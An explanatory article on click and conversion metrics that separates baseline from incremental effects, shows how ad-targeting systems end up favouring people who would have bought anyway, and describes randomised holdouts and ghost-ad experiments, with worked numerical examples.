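# Engagement and conversion metrics: changing what users want versus choosing users who would act anyway

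## What a click or conversion rate counts

A click-through rate is the share of showings of an ad or link that end in a click. A conversion rate is the share of people who go on to do something the advertiser or service wanted, such as buying a product or subscribing. Online services and advertisers compare campaigns by these rates and train machine-learning systems to raise them.

A system can raise its click or conversion rate by influencing people, which in some cases may include changing what they want. It can also raise the rate by directing its ads and recommendations at people who would have clicked or bought anyway. In that case, the rate rises while the total number of clicks or purchases hardly changes.

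Most of these systems use a model trained on past behaviour to predict how likely a user is to perform various actions on seeing an item, and they put the items with the best estimates first. Twitter's formula, reproduced in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, multiplied the predicted probability of each action by a weight and added up the results. Newer code that the company, now X, released in January 2026 combines 18 probabilities and one further metric in much the same way, with negative weights for outcomes such as blocking, according to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. Ads usually pass through an auction, where prediction also matters. Meta combines the advertiser's bid, a score for the ad's quality and the estimated chance that the user will take the desired action, as The Keyword explains in *Meta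 uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. These systems estimate what a user will do after seeing an item, but not what the same user would have done without it. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) argues that in marketing this omission directs effort to users who would have acted anyway.

### Two outcomes for every person

An ad made a difference if what happened differs from what would have happened without it. Statisticians express this comparison with two "potential outcomes" for one person, one action (such as a purchase) and one treatment (showing a particular ad, recommendation or notification). Y(1) is 1 if the person would act when treated and 0 if not. Y(0) is 1 if the person would act when untreated and 0 if not. The effect of the treatment on that person is Y(1) − Y(0).

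A person either sees an ad on Tuesday evening or doesn't, so nobody can observe what that person would have done in the other case. In *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform*, Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues (2017) call this by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Withholding the ad from the same person a week later doesn't solve the problem, because by then the person may have bought the product or still remember the ad.

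Averages over a group are more tractable. Chalasani and colleagues define the effect on treated people as the average of Y(1) among them minus the average of Y(0) among those same people. Moving one term to the other side gives an identity:

average of Y(1) among the treated = average of Y(0) among the treated + average of Y(1) − Y(0) among the treated

The left-hand side is the rate a company reports. The first term on the right is the baseline rate, the share of the treated group who would have acted without the treatment. The last term is the incremental effect, which marketers also call lift or uplift.

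Suppose a shop shows an ad to 100 people and 8 of them buy, but 6 would have bought without the ad. The 8% conversion rate combines a baseline rate of 6% with an incremental effect of 2 percentage points. The shop can count the 8 buyers in its sales records, but it can't tell from those records how many would have bought without the ad.

The purchase rate among people who never saw the ad shows what the treated group would have done without it only if the two groups are alike. If 2% of the people who never saw the ad buy, compared with 8% of those who did, the shop will credit its ad with 6 percentage points, even though 4 of them come from the difference in baseline rates between the groups. Chalasani and colleagues call that difference selection bias. It disappears on average when chance alone decides who sees the ad, which is why companies keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that isn't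 shown the ad.

Nobody can click on an ad that never appeared, so its baseline click rate is zero and every click is trivially incremental. It is more useful to ask whether the user would have reached the same page or video without the click. Someone who clicks on a shop's ad might otherwise have found the page through a search, and someone who clicks on a recommended video might have looked it up unprompted.

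### Four kinds of user

*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) lists direct marketers' names for four groups of people, based on whether they would act with the treatment and whether they would act without it. Sure things act either way. Persuadables act only if they receive the treatment. Lost causes don't act either way. Do-not-disturbs, also known as sleeping dogs, act only if left alone, because the treatment puts them off.

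A campaign can put off more people than it persuades. Radcliffe and Surry's *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* describes a mobile operator whose campaign to stop customers from leaving raised the share who left from 9% to 10%.

In the shop's group of 100, the 8 buyers might be 5 sure things and 3 persuadables. One more person would have bought if the ad hadn't irritated them, so the baseline is 6. The other 91 would not have bought with or without the ad. The incremental effect is the number of persuadables minus the number of people put off: 3 − 1 = 2. The same totals also fit other mixtures, such as 8 persuadables, 6 people put off and no sure things. A company that knows both averages exactly therefore knows only the net effect. It also cannot tell whether an individual buyer who saw the ad is a sure thing or a persuadable.

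Suppose the shop wants a 12% conversion rate. It can get there by finding different people or a better ad.

| | Original group and ad | Different 100 people, same ad | Original group, better ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure things | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Persuadables | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Put off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never act | 91 | 88 | 87 |
| **Buy after seeing the ad** | **8** | **12** | **12** |
| Would buy without it | 6 | 11 | 6 |
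| Incremental effect | 2 | 1 | 6 |

In the middle column, the rate rises through selection, because the treated group has a higher baseline rate. The ad produces half as many extra sales as before. In the right-hand column, the baseline stays the same and the effect triples. A system rewarded for conversions earns the same reward in both cases. Four people who would not have bought even with the old ad are persuadables with the better one, so a person's type depends on the treatment. The shop could also have raised the effect without changing the ad, by finding people on whom it works.

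US Bank mailed an offer for a high-value product to its whole customer base and made a profit on the incremental sales, measured against a control group. When it mailed only the 30% of customers whom a conventional model ranked as most likely to respond, incremental sales were almost exactly zero. Radcliffe and Surry, who report the case, attribute this to the model selecting people who would have bought anyway. They developed commercial software for a rival method, so they had reason to choose a striking example, but comparison with a control group is the right way to measure incremental sales.

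Real customers are less predictable than the four types suggest. A person may have a 9% chance of buying without an ad and a 10% chance with it. The identity also holds for probabilities. Stochastic Solutions' *Uplift modelling for selling* notes that raising one person's chance from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising another's from 9% to 10%, since each adds one purchase per hundred such people. But a system that ranks customers by their chance of buying after the ad will rank the second person higher.

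### Ways of adding an action

An experiment may show that an ad caused 6 additional purchases per 100 people. Selecting users who would have bought anyway cannot explain those 6, but the ad could have produced them in at least four ways.

The ad may have told people about a product they didn't know existed, or a price they didn't know. It may also have saved effort for people who already knew about the product and wanted it but would not have gone looking. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) begins its account of the economic study of advertising with remarks by Alfred Marshall, who valued advertising partly because it spared buyers fatigue and lost time. A notification that links to a new episode of a series the user already follows saves effort in much the same way.

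A treatment can also bring a purchase forward. *Types of customers*, a guide to uplift-modelling software, counts as persuadables some people who merely buy earlier when contacted. Whether an earlier purchase counts as an extra one depends on how long the analyst waits. Advertisers generally set a cut-off, which Chalasani and colleagues call the post-view window, and don't credit the ad with anything that happens later. If a customer buys today because of an ad but would otherwise have bought in three weeks, she is a persuadable under a seven-day window but a sure thing under a two-month window, so the longer window gives a smaller incremental effect.

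Finally, the ad may have changed what people want. A preference change is a lasting change in what a user would choose from the same options with the same information. This definition excludes passing moods and the cases above, in which the user's knowledge or circumstances changed but their wants did not. All four routes look the same in the sales records. A positive incremental effect therefore shows that the treatment increased sales, but further evidence is needed to show that it changed preferences.

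Economists have debated a similar distinction for about a century. According to Bagwell, the persuasive view dominated the first half of the twentieth century. Its adherents held that advertising changes consumers' tastes and creates loyalty to brands that barely differ, which makes buyers less sensitive to price and lets firms charge more. The informative view gained ground in the 1960s, chiefly among Chicago School economists. They argued that advertising makes it easier to find out what is on sale, where and at what price, which makes buyers more sensitive to price and helps new firms enter a market.

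Whether an extra purchase counts as a benefit to the buyer depends on one's view of how the ad works. In 1928, Dorothea Braithwaite treated demand before the advertising as the measure of what consumers truly wanted. By that standard, purchases that an ad induces are a distortion, and consumers benefit only if the price also falls. If the ad merely told people about something they already had reason to want, the same purchases are a gain.

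Data did not settle the dispute between the informative and persuasive views of advertising. In Bagwell's account, Lester Telser compared 42 consumer-goods industries in 1964 and found only a very weak link between heavy advertising and domination by a few firms, which favoured the informative view. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson then found higher profits in industries that advertised more, which favoured the persuasive view, but profitable firms may simply have more reason to advertise. Both studies infer how advertising affects buyers' thinking from industry totals. Bagwell concludes that no single view holds in all settings. *Information content of advertising* observes that most empirical work assumes in advance that advertising plays one role or the other.

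### Where information ends and preference begins

Some economists doubt that persuasive and informative advertising are distinct. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) remark that the distinction, if it exists, must be "one of purpose or effect, not of content". For example, a plain and accurate offer to sell a dollar bill for ten cents is highly persuasive, and an absurd boast that a machine gun would have saved Napoleon still conveys that he had no machine guns.

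Stigler and Becker claim more broadly that economists never need to suppose that advertising changes tastes. People want underlying things, such as prestige, and buy products to produce them. Write prestige as Z = g × x, where x is the number of pairs of shoes bought and g is the prestige the buyer believes each pair delivers. If a pair costs p, a unit of prestige costs p/g. Suppose a pair costs $100 and an advertising campaign raises g from 1 to 1.25. A unit of prestige then costs $80 instead of $100, and the buyer may well want more shoes even though their taste for prestige hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker treat music similarly. Listening builds skill, so each further hour yields more enjoyment, and people listen more because the same enjoyment now takes less time to produce.

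Under this scheme the buyer's belief may be false, so a successful deception counts as a price cut. The scheme also assumes that tastes are stable, which admittedly can't be proved directly and is meant to be judged by its usefulness. The argument shows that one can describe a rise in demand without mentioning a change of taste, but it is not evidence that tastes stayed the same.

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, which Bagwell calls the complementary view. They treat an ad as something people consume alongside the product. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* quotes Murphy's comparison with films and popcorn, each of which makes people want the other without changing their tastes. An ad that stirs up envy or anxiety can lower a viewer's wellbeing and still raise demand for the product.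 Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, noted that the model fits an ad that makes people discontented with what they own as well as it fits one that makes a pair of shoes feel glamorous. Because it fits both so easily, the model is of limited help in finding out what an ad did to its audience. Bagwell adds that its predictions often depend on assumptions about functions that nobody can observe.

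Defining preference change by choice, with options and information held fixed, avoids part of this dispute. Suppose a listener who knew both jazz and pop well gets jazz recommendations for a year and then picks jazz where she used to pick pop. Her preference has changed by this definition, even if Stigler and Becker would say that jazz now takes her less effort to enjoy. A viewer who learns of a new video channel and starts watching it has not changed her preference, or not yet. zdgroff (2021) makes this distinction in a forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* In a reply, Ozzie Gooen calls the difference between preferences and information "a thin line" and asks which side of it the division over abortion falls on. Months of political videos contain claims of fact, and they may also alter what a viewer cares about. To hold information fixed,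 a researcher would need a second viewer who had learned the same facts without watching the videos, and it is hard to say how to arrange that for much of what people absorb from a feed.

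## How optimisation picks people who would have acted anyway

Selection can arise without anyone intending it, because it follows from how a system collects data, learns from it and spends the advertiser's money. A shoe shop's Facebook campaign illustrates this.

### From one purchase to the next ad

A shop installs a "pixel", a few lines of code on its website that report purchases to Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta uses the reports to train a model that predicts which users are likely to buy, and it shifts the ads towards those users while the campaign runs. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a campaign to collect likes for a Facebook page. If only women like the page, showing the ad to men wastes money, so the system shows it to more women. The paper adds that when the goal is purchases, this method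 offers "no guarantee" of extra ones. Most large advertising platforms offer a similar tool.

In the simplest version of such a model, each ad shown becomes a training example, labelled 1 if a purchase followed and 0 if not. From many examples, the model estimates how likely a person with a given age, location and browsing history is to buy after seeing the ad. This is the average of Y(1) for people of that kind, and the labels contain no information about Y(0).

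The estimate then determines where the ads go. When a user opens a page, advertisers' systems bid for the ad space on it, and a natural bid is the value of a sale multiplied by the chance of making one. If a sale is worth $40 to the shop, a user with a 21% chance of buying justifies a bid of $8.40, and a user with a 6% chance justifies $2.40. The shop therefore tends to win the auctions for likely buyers. Chalasani and colleagues point out that when a bid loses, another advertiser presumably valued that user more, so the people who see a shop's ad also differ systematically from those for whom the shop bid and lost.

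When a user buys after seeing an ad, an attribution rule credits the sale to the ad. One common rule credits the last ad the buyer saw or clicked. If a customer decides on Monday to buy shoes on Friday and happens to see an ad for them on Thursday, the campaign report counts her purchase as a success. The purchase also joins the training data for the next model, which is then more likely to select people like her to see the ad.

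Repeated optimisation makes this harder to correct. Wei and colleagues warn that a system which learns only from its own logs, without trying alternatives, produces "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A group that receives few ads generates few examples, so the system may never collect enough data to show that the ad works well on that group. In a group that nearly always receives ads, the company has few untreated people from whom to estimate the baseline rate.

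Recommendation systems can go through the same cycle with clicks or viewing time in place of purchases. A viewer who never misses an episode of a series will probably watch the new one when a video service recommends it, and the service's next model will count that as a good recommendation. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026), written at the fantasy-sports platform Dream11, describes a further risk that a system may start giving everyone the options that seem to earn the most, even though the high earnings came from a few heavy users.

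### Why a high baseline carries no penalty

Two formulas from Lewis and Wong (2018), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, show where the problem lies. Both researchers worked at Netflix, which buys a great deal of advertising. Let α be a person's baseline chance of buying, β the incremental effect of one ad, and c the price of the ad. Then:

cost per credited sale = c / (α + β)

cost per extra sale = c / β

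Adding a percentage point to α lowers the cost per credited sale by exactly as much as adding one to β, so a system that minimises this cost treats the two the same. Lewis and Wong note that ad effects tend to be small, so differences between people in α can easily outweigh differences in β, and the system ends up ranking people mostly by their baseline.

Showing the ad is profitable if β multiplied by the gross profit on a sale exceeds c, regardless of α. Lewis and Wong conclude that the standard tools "optimize for the 'wrong' metric". A more accurate model of who will buy doesn't solve the problem, because it is also better at finding people who would have bought anyway.

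Some selection would remain even if no model chose the audience. Marketers aim at their best prospects, and rival advertisers compete for the same people. Users also decide when to be online. Someone who spends the whole evening on the internet sees more ads than someone who doesn't, and has more opportunities to shop.

Retargeting, which means advertising to people who have already visited the shop's website, is an extreme case. The ad often shows the shoes they looked at. Visiting a product page is a strong sign that someone may buy, so a model that predicts purchases will rank these visitors highly, although many of them would have come back without seeing an ad. Attribution adds to the problem if the last ad before a purchase gets the credit, because the surest way to earn credit is then to reach people who are about to pay.

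Ads shown on searches for a brand's own name can be even more extreme. Someone who searches for a shop by name probably wants its website, and a free link to it usually appears just below the ad. Without the ad, most people who click on it would have clicked on the link. But the ad gets a high click-through rate and credit for whatever they buy. Lewis and Wong recall that researchers at eBay found the company had badly misallocated its advertising money by relying on sales credited to clicks. An ad on a brand's own name can still pay for itself if a rival would otherwise take the top position and draw some customers away.

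### Three groups of customers

Suppose a shop has $1,000 to spend on an ad that costs $1 per person to show. It can choose among three groups of 1,000 people. Loyal customers buy often, undecided people know the shop but rarely buy, and lapsed customers have mostly stopped buying. Each row of the table gives the result of spending the whole budget on one group.

| | Loyal | Undecided | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
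| Buy without the ad | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| Buy with the ad | 21% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Credited sales | 210 | 60 | 15 |
| Extra sales | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Cost per credited sale | $4.76 | $16.67 | $66.67 |
| Cost per extra sale | $100 | $25 | $200 |
| Shop's total sales, all groups | 240 | 270 | 235 |

With no ads, the shop would sell 230 pairs. Advertising to loyal customers costs less than a third as much per credited sale as advertising to the undecided, but four times as much per extra sale. If the shop chooses whom to target by cost per credited sale, it will sell 240 pairs when it could have sold 270 for the same money.

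A learning system will find the loyal customers quickly. Suppose it starts with no data and spreads its first 1,000 ads evenly across the three groups. It is credited with 95 sales, of which the ads caused about 18. It also learns that 21% of loyal customers buy after seeing the ad, compared with 6% and 1.5% in the other groups, so it spends the next campaign's budget on loyal customers. Credited sales rise from 95 to 210, while extra sales fall from 18 to 10. The system's predictions were all accurate, and the campaign report shows its performance more than doubling.

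Percentages can mislead in the other direction. The ad raises sales by 5% among loyal customers and 50% among lapsed ones, but the lapsed group produces only half as many extra sales. Lewis and Wong therefore advise advertisers to look at the number of extra sales and the cost of each.

If the shop makes a gross profit of $40 on each sale, showing an ad to a loyal customer adds an average of 40 cents in profit, compared with $1.60 for an undecided person and 20 cents for a lapsed customer. At $1 an ad, only the undecided are worth advertising to. The bidding rule described earlier would allow bids of up to $8.40 to reach a loyal customer.

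### Who gains and who loses

Many shops leave the bidding to an advertising company, which they may pay per ad shown, per click or per credited sale. Paying per sale looks safest, because an ad that leads to no purchase costs the shop nothing.

Say the advertising company buys the space at $1 an ad and charges the shop $10 for every credited sale. If it shows all 1,000 ads to loyal customers, it collects $2,100 and keeps $1,100 after paying for the space. The shop makes $400 from the 10 extra sales and pays out $2,100, leaving it $1,700 worse off than if it had not advertised. In its campaign report, however, the shop appears to have gained $6,300, because the ads are credited with all 210 sales, each of which made $40 before the $10 fee.

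If the advertising company had advertised to the undecided customers instead, the shop would have made $1,600 from 40 extra sales and paid $600 for 60 credited ones, a gain of $1,000. But the advertising company would have lost $400, so it has a financial incentive to choose the loyal customers, and it can do so without misreporting any sales.

A lower fee would reduce the shop's losses, but the company would still prefer loyal customers. They generate 3.5 times as many credited sales as undecided customers, so they bring in 3.5 times as much at any fee. The company needs a fee of at least $16.67 per credited sale to break even on undecided customers, and at that fee loyal customers would bring in $3,500.

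Frick, Belo and Telang (2023) modelled this conflict in *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*. In their model, the advertiser and the advertising platform agree on whom to target if ads work best on people who are already likely to act. If ads work best on people who are unlikely to act otherwise, the platform targets people the advertiser doesn't want. To find out which case applied in a real retargeting campaign, the researchers ran a randomised experiment on 208,538 consumers.

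The platform targeted consumers who were more likely to buy, as its contract encouraged it to. Frick and colleagues found no evidence that the ads worked better on those consumers. They estimated that the platform's bidding reduced the advertiser's profit and left the platform, the advertiser and consumers worse off overall. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the ads worked equally well on everyone, and people in a retargeting campaign have already shown some interest, so the result may not hold for other audiences. But the advertiser would lose even if the ads did work equally well, since it would be paying more to reach likely buyers and getting nothing extra in return.

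They propose that the advertiser restrict the platform to consumers who are profitable, judging by estimates of each person's baseline and the ad's effect on them. In the example, the shop would give the advertising company a list of undecided people and offer, say, $20 per credited sale. The company would collect $1,200 and make $200, and the shop would make $400. But to draw up the list, the shop would first have to measure how the ad affects each group.

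### When likely buyers also respond most

The shop's loss depends on the numbers in the table. If the ad raised the share of loyal customers who buy from 20% to 28%, they would be the best target by either measure, with 80 extra sales at $12.50 each. Selecting people with a high baseline is wasteful only when better targets are available or the effect is too small to cover the ad's cost.

In a trial of student-aid reminders, the baseline was high and the effect was also large. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural-science organisation ideas42 tested reminders on community-college students who had not renewed by February. Randomly chosen students received a series of texts and emails on top of the college's usual messages. One text said that many people finish the form in 30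 minutes or less, and others gave the location and opening hours of a help desk. The messages were meant to get students to file by 30 June, a non-binding priority deadline.

The 2017 trial covered 25,167 students at three colleges, half of whom received the reminders. The share who filed on time was 37% without reminders and 43% with them. In 2018, with 40,638 students at five colleges, reminders raised the share from 38% to 50%.

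In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the 2017 data to ask which students the university should have chosen if it could have reminded only half of them. Because the reminders were assigned at random, they could estimate the result of any selection rule without trying it out, by comparing students the rule would have picked who had received reminders with those it would have picked who had not. They also divided the data into ten parts and judged each rule only on students whose records had not been used to build it.

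Reminding the students who were least likely to file on their own did worse than choosing students at random, even though these students seem to need reminders most and targeting them avoids reminding those who would almost certainly file anyway. Reminding the least likely half would have raised on-time filing from 36.5% to about 38.5%, less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone, whereas reminding a random half would have achieved half of that gain. Starting with the students who were most likely to file worked much better.

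The researchers also tried a causal forest, a method that estimates how much the reminders affect different kinds of student and picks the students with the largest estimated effects. It achieved about 68% of the full gain (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%). Choosing the students most likely to file did better than this when the university could remind a large share of students. The best rule gave priority to students with a middling chance of filing and put those with a low chance last. It achieved about 75% of the gain (interval 67% to 84%).

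Athey and colleagues think that a gentle reminder works mainly on students who are already close to filing. Students who are unlikely to file may have obstacles that a text message can't remove. Students who had already dropped out when the reminders went out responded less than those still enrolled, which fits this explanation. The trial measured filing by the deadline, though, so some of the extra filings may have come from students who would otherwise have filed in July.

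The best rule came from a simple model in which the reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. The odds are the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. If a reminder multiplies the odds by 1.5, a student's chance of filing changes as follows:

| Chance without a reminder | Chance with a reminder | Gain in percentage points |
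|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 27.3% | 7.3 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 |

The gain is largest for people with a middling chance of filing. It is small for people with a 2% chance, because almost none of them are close to filing, and for people with a 95% chance, because almost all of them will file regardless.

This model complicates the criticism of conversion-seeking systems. Far fewer than half of the people who see a typical ad go on to buy. If ads multiplied everyone's odds equally, then across nearly the whole audience they would have a larger effect on people who were already more likely to buy, and a system that looked for likely buyers would find extra sales too. The shop fared badly because its ad roughly tripled the odds of a purchase among the undecided but raised them by only about 6% among loyal customers.

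Which pattern holds has to be established case by case. An ad may tell a shop's loyal customers little they don't already know, whereas a deadline reminder can help people who already intend to meet the deadline. Athey and colleagues say that both the high-baseline rule and the low-baseline rule could have seemed sensible in advance, and that only the experiment showed which one worked. They also cite Ascarza (2018), a study of efforts to keep customers from leaving, in which targeting the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than targeting those on whom the effort had the largest estimated effect.

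Evidence from advertising shows that campaigns aimed at likely buyers can bring in extra customers. For one week in autumn 2021, Wernerfelt and colleagues ran experiments within 70,909 live campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Meta aimed the ads at likely buyers in one small slice of each campaign's audience, and at people likely to click in another. The researchers withheld the ads from a random tenth of each slice and compared purchases.

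When the ads went to likely buyers, the median cost of an extra customer was $38.16. Aiming them at likely clickers instead would raise that cost to $49.93, so $1,000 would bring in about 20 extra customers rather than about 26. The researchers estimated that roughly 90% of the campaigns would do worse with clicks as the goal. Ads aimed at likely buyers had also produced substantially more customers per dollar six months later, so they probably did more than bring purchases forward by a few days. Later ads to the same people may account for part of that difference.

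Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time, although the company had no right to block publication over the results. The main figures leave out campaigns with few sales, and including them raised the cost of an extra customer. More importantly here, both versions of each campaign ranked people by how likely they were to act. The experiment shows that likely buyers were better targets than likely clickers, but it did not compare either group with the people the ads would have influenced most.

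## Randomised holdouts and what they have found

A holdout gives a reliable baseline rate if the company chooses it at random before anyone sees the ad. Suppose a company randomly splits a million people into a test group, who can be shown a shop's ad, and a control group, who can't. Each group gets about half of the frequent shoppers and about half of the people whose shoes have just worn out. The same is true of every other trait, including those no company has recorded. If nobody saw the ad, the two groups would buy at nearly the same rate, with a chance difference that shrinks as the groups grow.

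The lottery must take place before the advertising starts. The ad system can then target likely buyers in the test group without biasing the comparison between the groups, because the control group contains just as many of them. If the shop instead advertised for a month and then drew its control group from the people it hadn't reached, it would be comparing likely buyers with unlikely ones.

### An example with a million people

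Not everyone in the test group sees the ad, because some people don't go online during the campaign and the shop loses every auction for others. Suppose the ad reaches 200,000 of the 500,000 people in the test group. If the shop had also advertised to the 500,000 people in the control group, the ad would have reached 200,000 of them too.

| | Test group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by the 200,000 reachable people | 3,400 | 3,000 |
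| Purchases by the other 300,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **All purchases** | **5,400** | **5,000** |

The purchase rate was 1.7% among people who saw the ad and 1.5% among their counterparts in the control group. The ad therefore raised the rate by 0.2 percentage points, which amounts to 400 extra sales.

An analyst without a control group might compare the people who saw the ad with the 300,000 in the test group who didn't. Of the people who didn't see it, 0.67% bought, so the ad would seem to have added 1.03 percentage points, about five times its true effect. The excess of 0.83 points is the difference in baseline purchase rates, which were 1.5% for the people the ad reached and 0.67% for the rest.

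In practice, the shop can't fill in the whole table. Nobody in the control group saw the ad, so ordinary records don't show which 200,000 of them would have seen it. Researchers can do without that information, or get it by showing the control group a placebo ad or recording when the shop's ad would have appeared.

### Comparing everyone assigned

The simplest approach is to compare everyone in the test group with everyone in the control group, whether or not they saw the ad. In the test group 1.08% of people bought, compared with 1.00% in the control group. Statisticians call this difference of 0.08 percentage points the intention-to-treat effect. The ad can't have affected people it never reached, so the entire difference must come from the 40% it did reach. Dividing 0.08 by 0.4 gives the correct effect on those people, 0.2 percentage points.

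This comparison needs no special ads. A company that cannot assign individuals to groups can still use it by switching off its ads in randomly chosen regions.

Its weakness is imprecision. When purchases are rare, their number varies by chance by roughly its square root. The difference between 5,400 and 5,000 purchases therefore has a standard error, or typical random error, of about √(5,400 + 5,000) = 102 purchases. The 400 extra sales are 3.9 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that the ad worked. But 4,000 of the purchases in the comparison add only noise, because they came from people whom the ad didn't reach or, in the holdout group, wouldn't have reached.

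The estimate gets noisier as the ad reaches a smaller share of people. Suppose the shop had put 5 million people in each group and still reached only 200,000. The unreached people in the two groups would have made about 64,000 purchases, and the same 400 extra sales would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the shop could not rule out luck.

In many ad experiments, only a small share of the people assigned to the ad group see the ad, according to *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016). Platforms often decide who is eligible for a campaign as users arrive, so no list of eligible people exists in advance. The researcher may then have to compare everyone who was online, of whom perhaps 3% or fewer saw the ad.

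### Showing the control group a placebo ad

The platform can identify control users who would have seen the shop's ad by showing them an unrelated ad in its place. Johnson and colleagues imagine a shoe company whose control group sees ads for a charity that rescues sea turtles. The analyst can then compare control users who saw the charity's ad with test users who saw the shoe ad, and leave everyone else out.

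The analyst can also discard purchases that people made before their first ad, since the ad can't have caused them. In an earlier experiment that Johnson and colleagues cite, these two steps made the estimate 31% more precise. Without them, the same precision would have required more than twice as many people.

Placebo ads cost money, however. The shop in the example would need to buy as much space for turtles as for shoes. Advertisers may save money by using a smaller control group, but an even split gives the most precise result. Of 25 display-ad experiments at Yahoo, only 8 used placebo ads, and the average control group contained a third of the users.

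Placebo ads stop working when the platform optimises delivery. A system that learns from clicks may show more shoe ads to women who visit fashion sites and more turtle ads to men who visit nature sites. The women would buy more shoes even without an ad, so this brings back the selection bias that the lottery removed. If 1% of the people who saw the turtle ad bought shoes, the shop would measure an effect of 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.2. Johnson and colleagues reported that two-thirds of online display spending already went through systems that optimise in this way.

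One Google product partly solved this problem by presenting the two ads to the optimising system as a single ad, so the system could not treat them differently. It delivered both ads in the same way, but to a mixture of shoe lovers and nature lovers. The experiment therefore measured the effect on a different audience from the one a normal shoe campaign would reach.

Using a charity's ad as the comparison can also understate what the shoe company would lose by withdrawing its own ad. If the company stopped advertising, rivals would take some of the space, and part of the ad's value may lie in keeping their ads off the page.

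### Recording which control users would have seen the ad

Johnson and colleagues proposed that the platform show control users whatever ads they would see if the shop weren't advertising. The platform would also run a simulated auction that includes the shop's ad and record each time that ad would have won. The researchers call each such record a "ghost ad". The shop pays nothing for the ads control users see.

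The analyst can then compare the 3,400 purchases by people who saw the ad with the 3,000 by people who would have seen it. The standard error falls from 102 purchases to √(3,400 + 3,000) = 80, so the 400 extra sales are 5 standard errors from zero instead of 3.9. The shop would need about 1.6 times as many people to get the same precision by comparing everyone assigned.

The simulated auction can be wrong, because an ad platform doesn't always control what appears on a page. A website may have a secret minimum price or refuse certain advertisers. In the test group the platform can see that a website rejected the ad, but in the control group it can't tell which websites would have. Google's version therefore makes the same prediction for both groups before the real auction takes place. It compares all the people who were likely to see the ad, according to the prediction, and corrects for cases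 in which the ad didn't appear:

effect on people who saw the ad = (purchase rate of predicted test users − purchase rate of predicted control users) / share of predicted test users who saw the ad

If the predicted groups differed by 0.18 percentage points and 90% of the predicted test users saw the ad, the effect on those who saw it would be 0.2 points. Comparing test users who actually saw the ad with control users who were only predicted to see it would be wrong, because only the control group would include cases where the ad would have been rejected. Johnson and colleagues say this is a common misconception.

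On platforms that respond to individual behaviour, ghost ads match the real ones only up to the first ad. If that ad sends a test user to the shop's website, a retargeting system may show her many more, then stop if she buys. Nobody knows which control users would have reacted the same way, so their later ghost ads follow a different pattern. The first ad is enough to identify the right people and measure the campaign's total effect on them. But an analyst who compared test and control users with ten ads each, for example, would be comparing different kinds of people.

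The advertiser's other campaigns can also interfere with a holdout. If the platform fills a withheld slot with another ad from the same advertiser, the control group sees more of that advertiser's other ads than the test group does.

Only a company that can see how the auction works can record ghost ads, and Google's team spent three years building its system. Advertising companies that buy space from such platforms have less information. Chalasani and colleagues describe a method for these companies. It also assigns users at random, but it corrects statistically for the kinds of people whose auctions the advertiser wins, rather than identifying the control users who would have seen the ad.

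Tracking can fail in any of these designs. Many ad systems recognise a browser by its cookie, a small file that the user can delete. Someone with a laptop and a phone may be in the test group on one and the control group on the other, or may see an ad on the phone and buy on the laptop. Johnson and colleagues expect such errors to make ads look less effective than they are.

A holdout also costs the shop any profitable sales that the withheld ads would have produced, as *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) points out. In the example, the shop gives up about 400 sales. Holding out fewer people would reduce that loss but make the baseline less precise. While the shop is unsure whether its campaign works, it may do better to advertise to a small group and hold out everyone else. Johnson and colleagues calculate that reducing an experiment's test group from 70% of users to 30%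 would keep it just as precise and save 58% of the advertising budget.

### Retargeting and other display ads

Johnson and colleagues used Google's system to test a retargeting campaign by an online retailer of clothing and sporting goods in the winter of 2014. The ads targeted people who had looked at a product, or left one in a basket or on a wish list, in the previous 30 days. For two weeks, the system withheld the ads from a random 30% of those people.

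In the test group, 396,793 people were likely to see at least one ad, and 9,409 of them bought something afterwards. Judging by the control group, 8,393 (about 89%) of those buyers would have bought without the ads. The campaign therefore added 1,016 buyers, an increase of 12%. Crediting the ads with all 9,409 buyers would overstate the effect roughly ninefold.

The ads still appear to have been worth buying. They cost $30,500 and brought in about $110,000 of extra sales (standard error $32,000). At that estimate, the campaign paid for itself within two weeks if the retailer's gross margin on the extra sales was above 28%.

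Comparing everyone assigned gave a higher figure, about $265,000, but with a standard error four times as large. The two results are statistically compatible. With this comparison, the experiment would have needed about 17 times as many people to match the precision of the ghost-ad estimate.

One of the three researchers worked at Google, which sold the ads, and the retailer had helped develop the system. The campaign shows that ads aimed at likely buyers can increase sales enough to pay for themselves even when most showings are wasted, but a single campaign can't show how retargeting usually performs.

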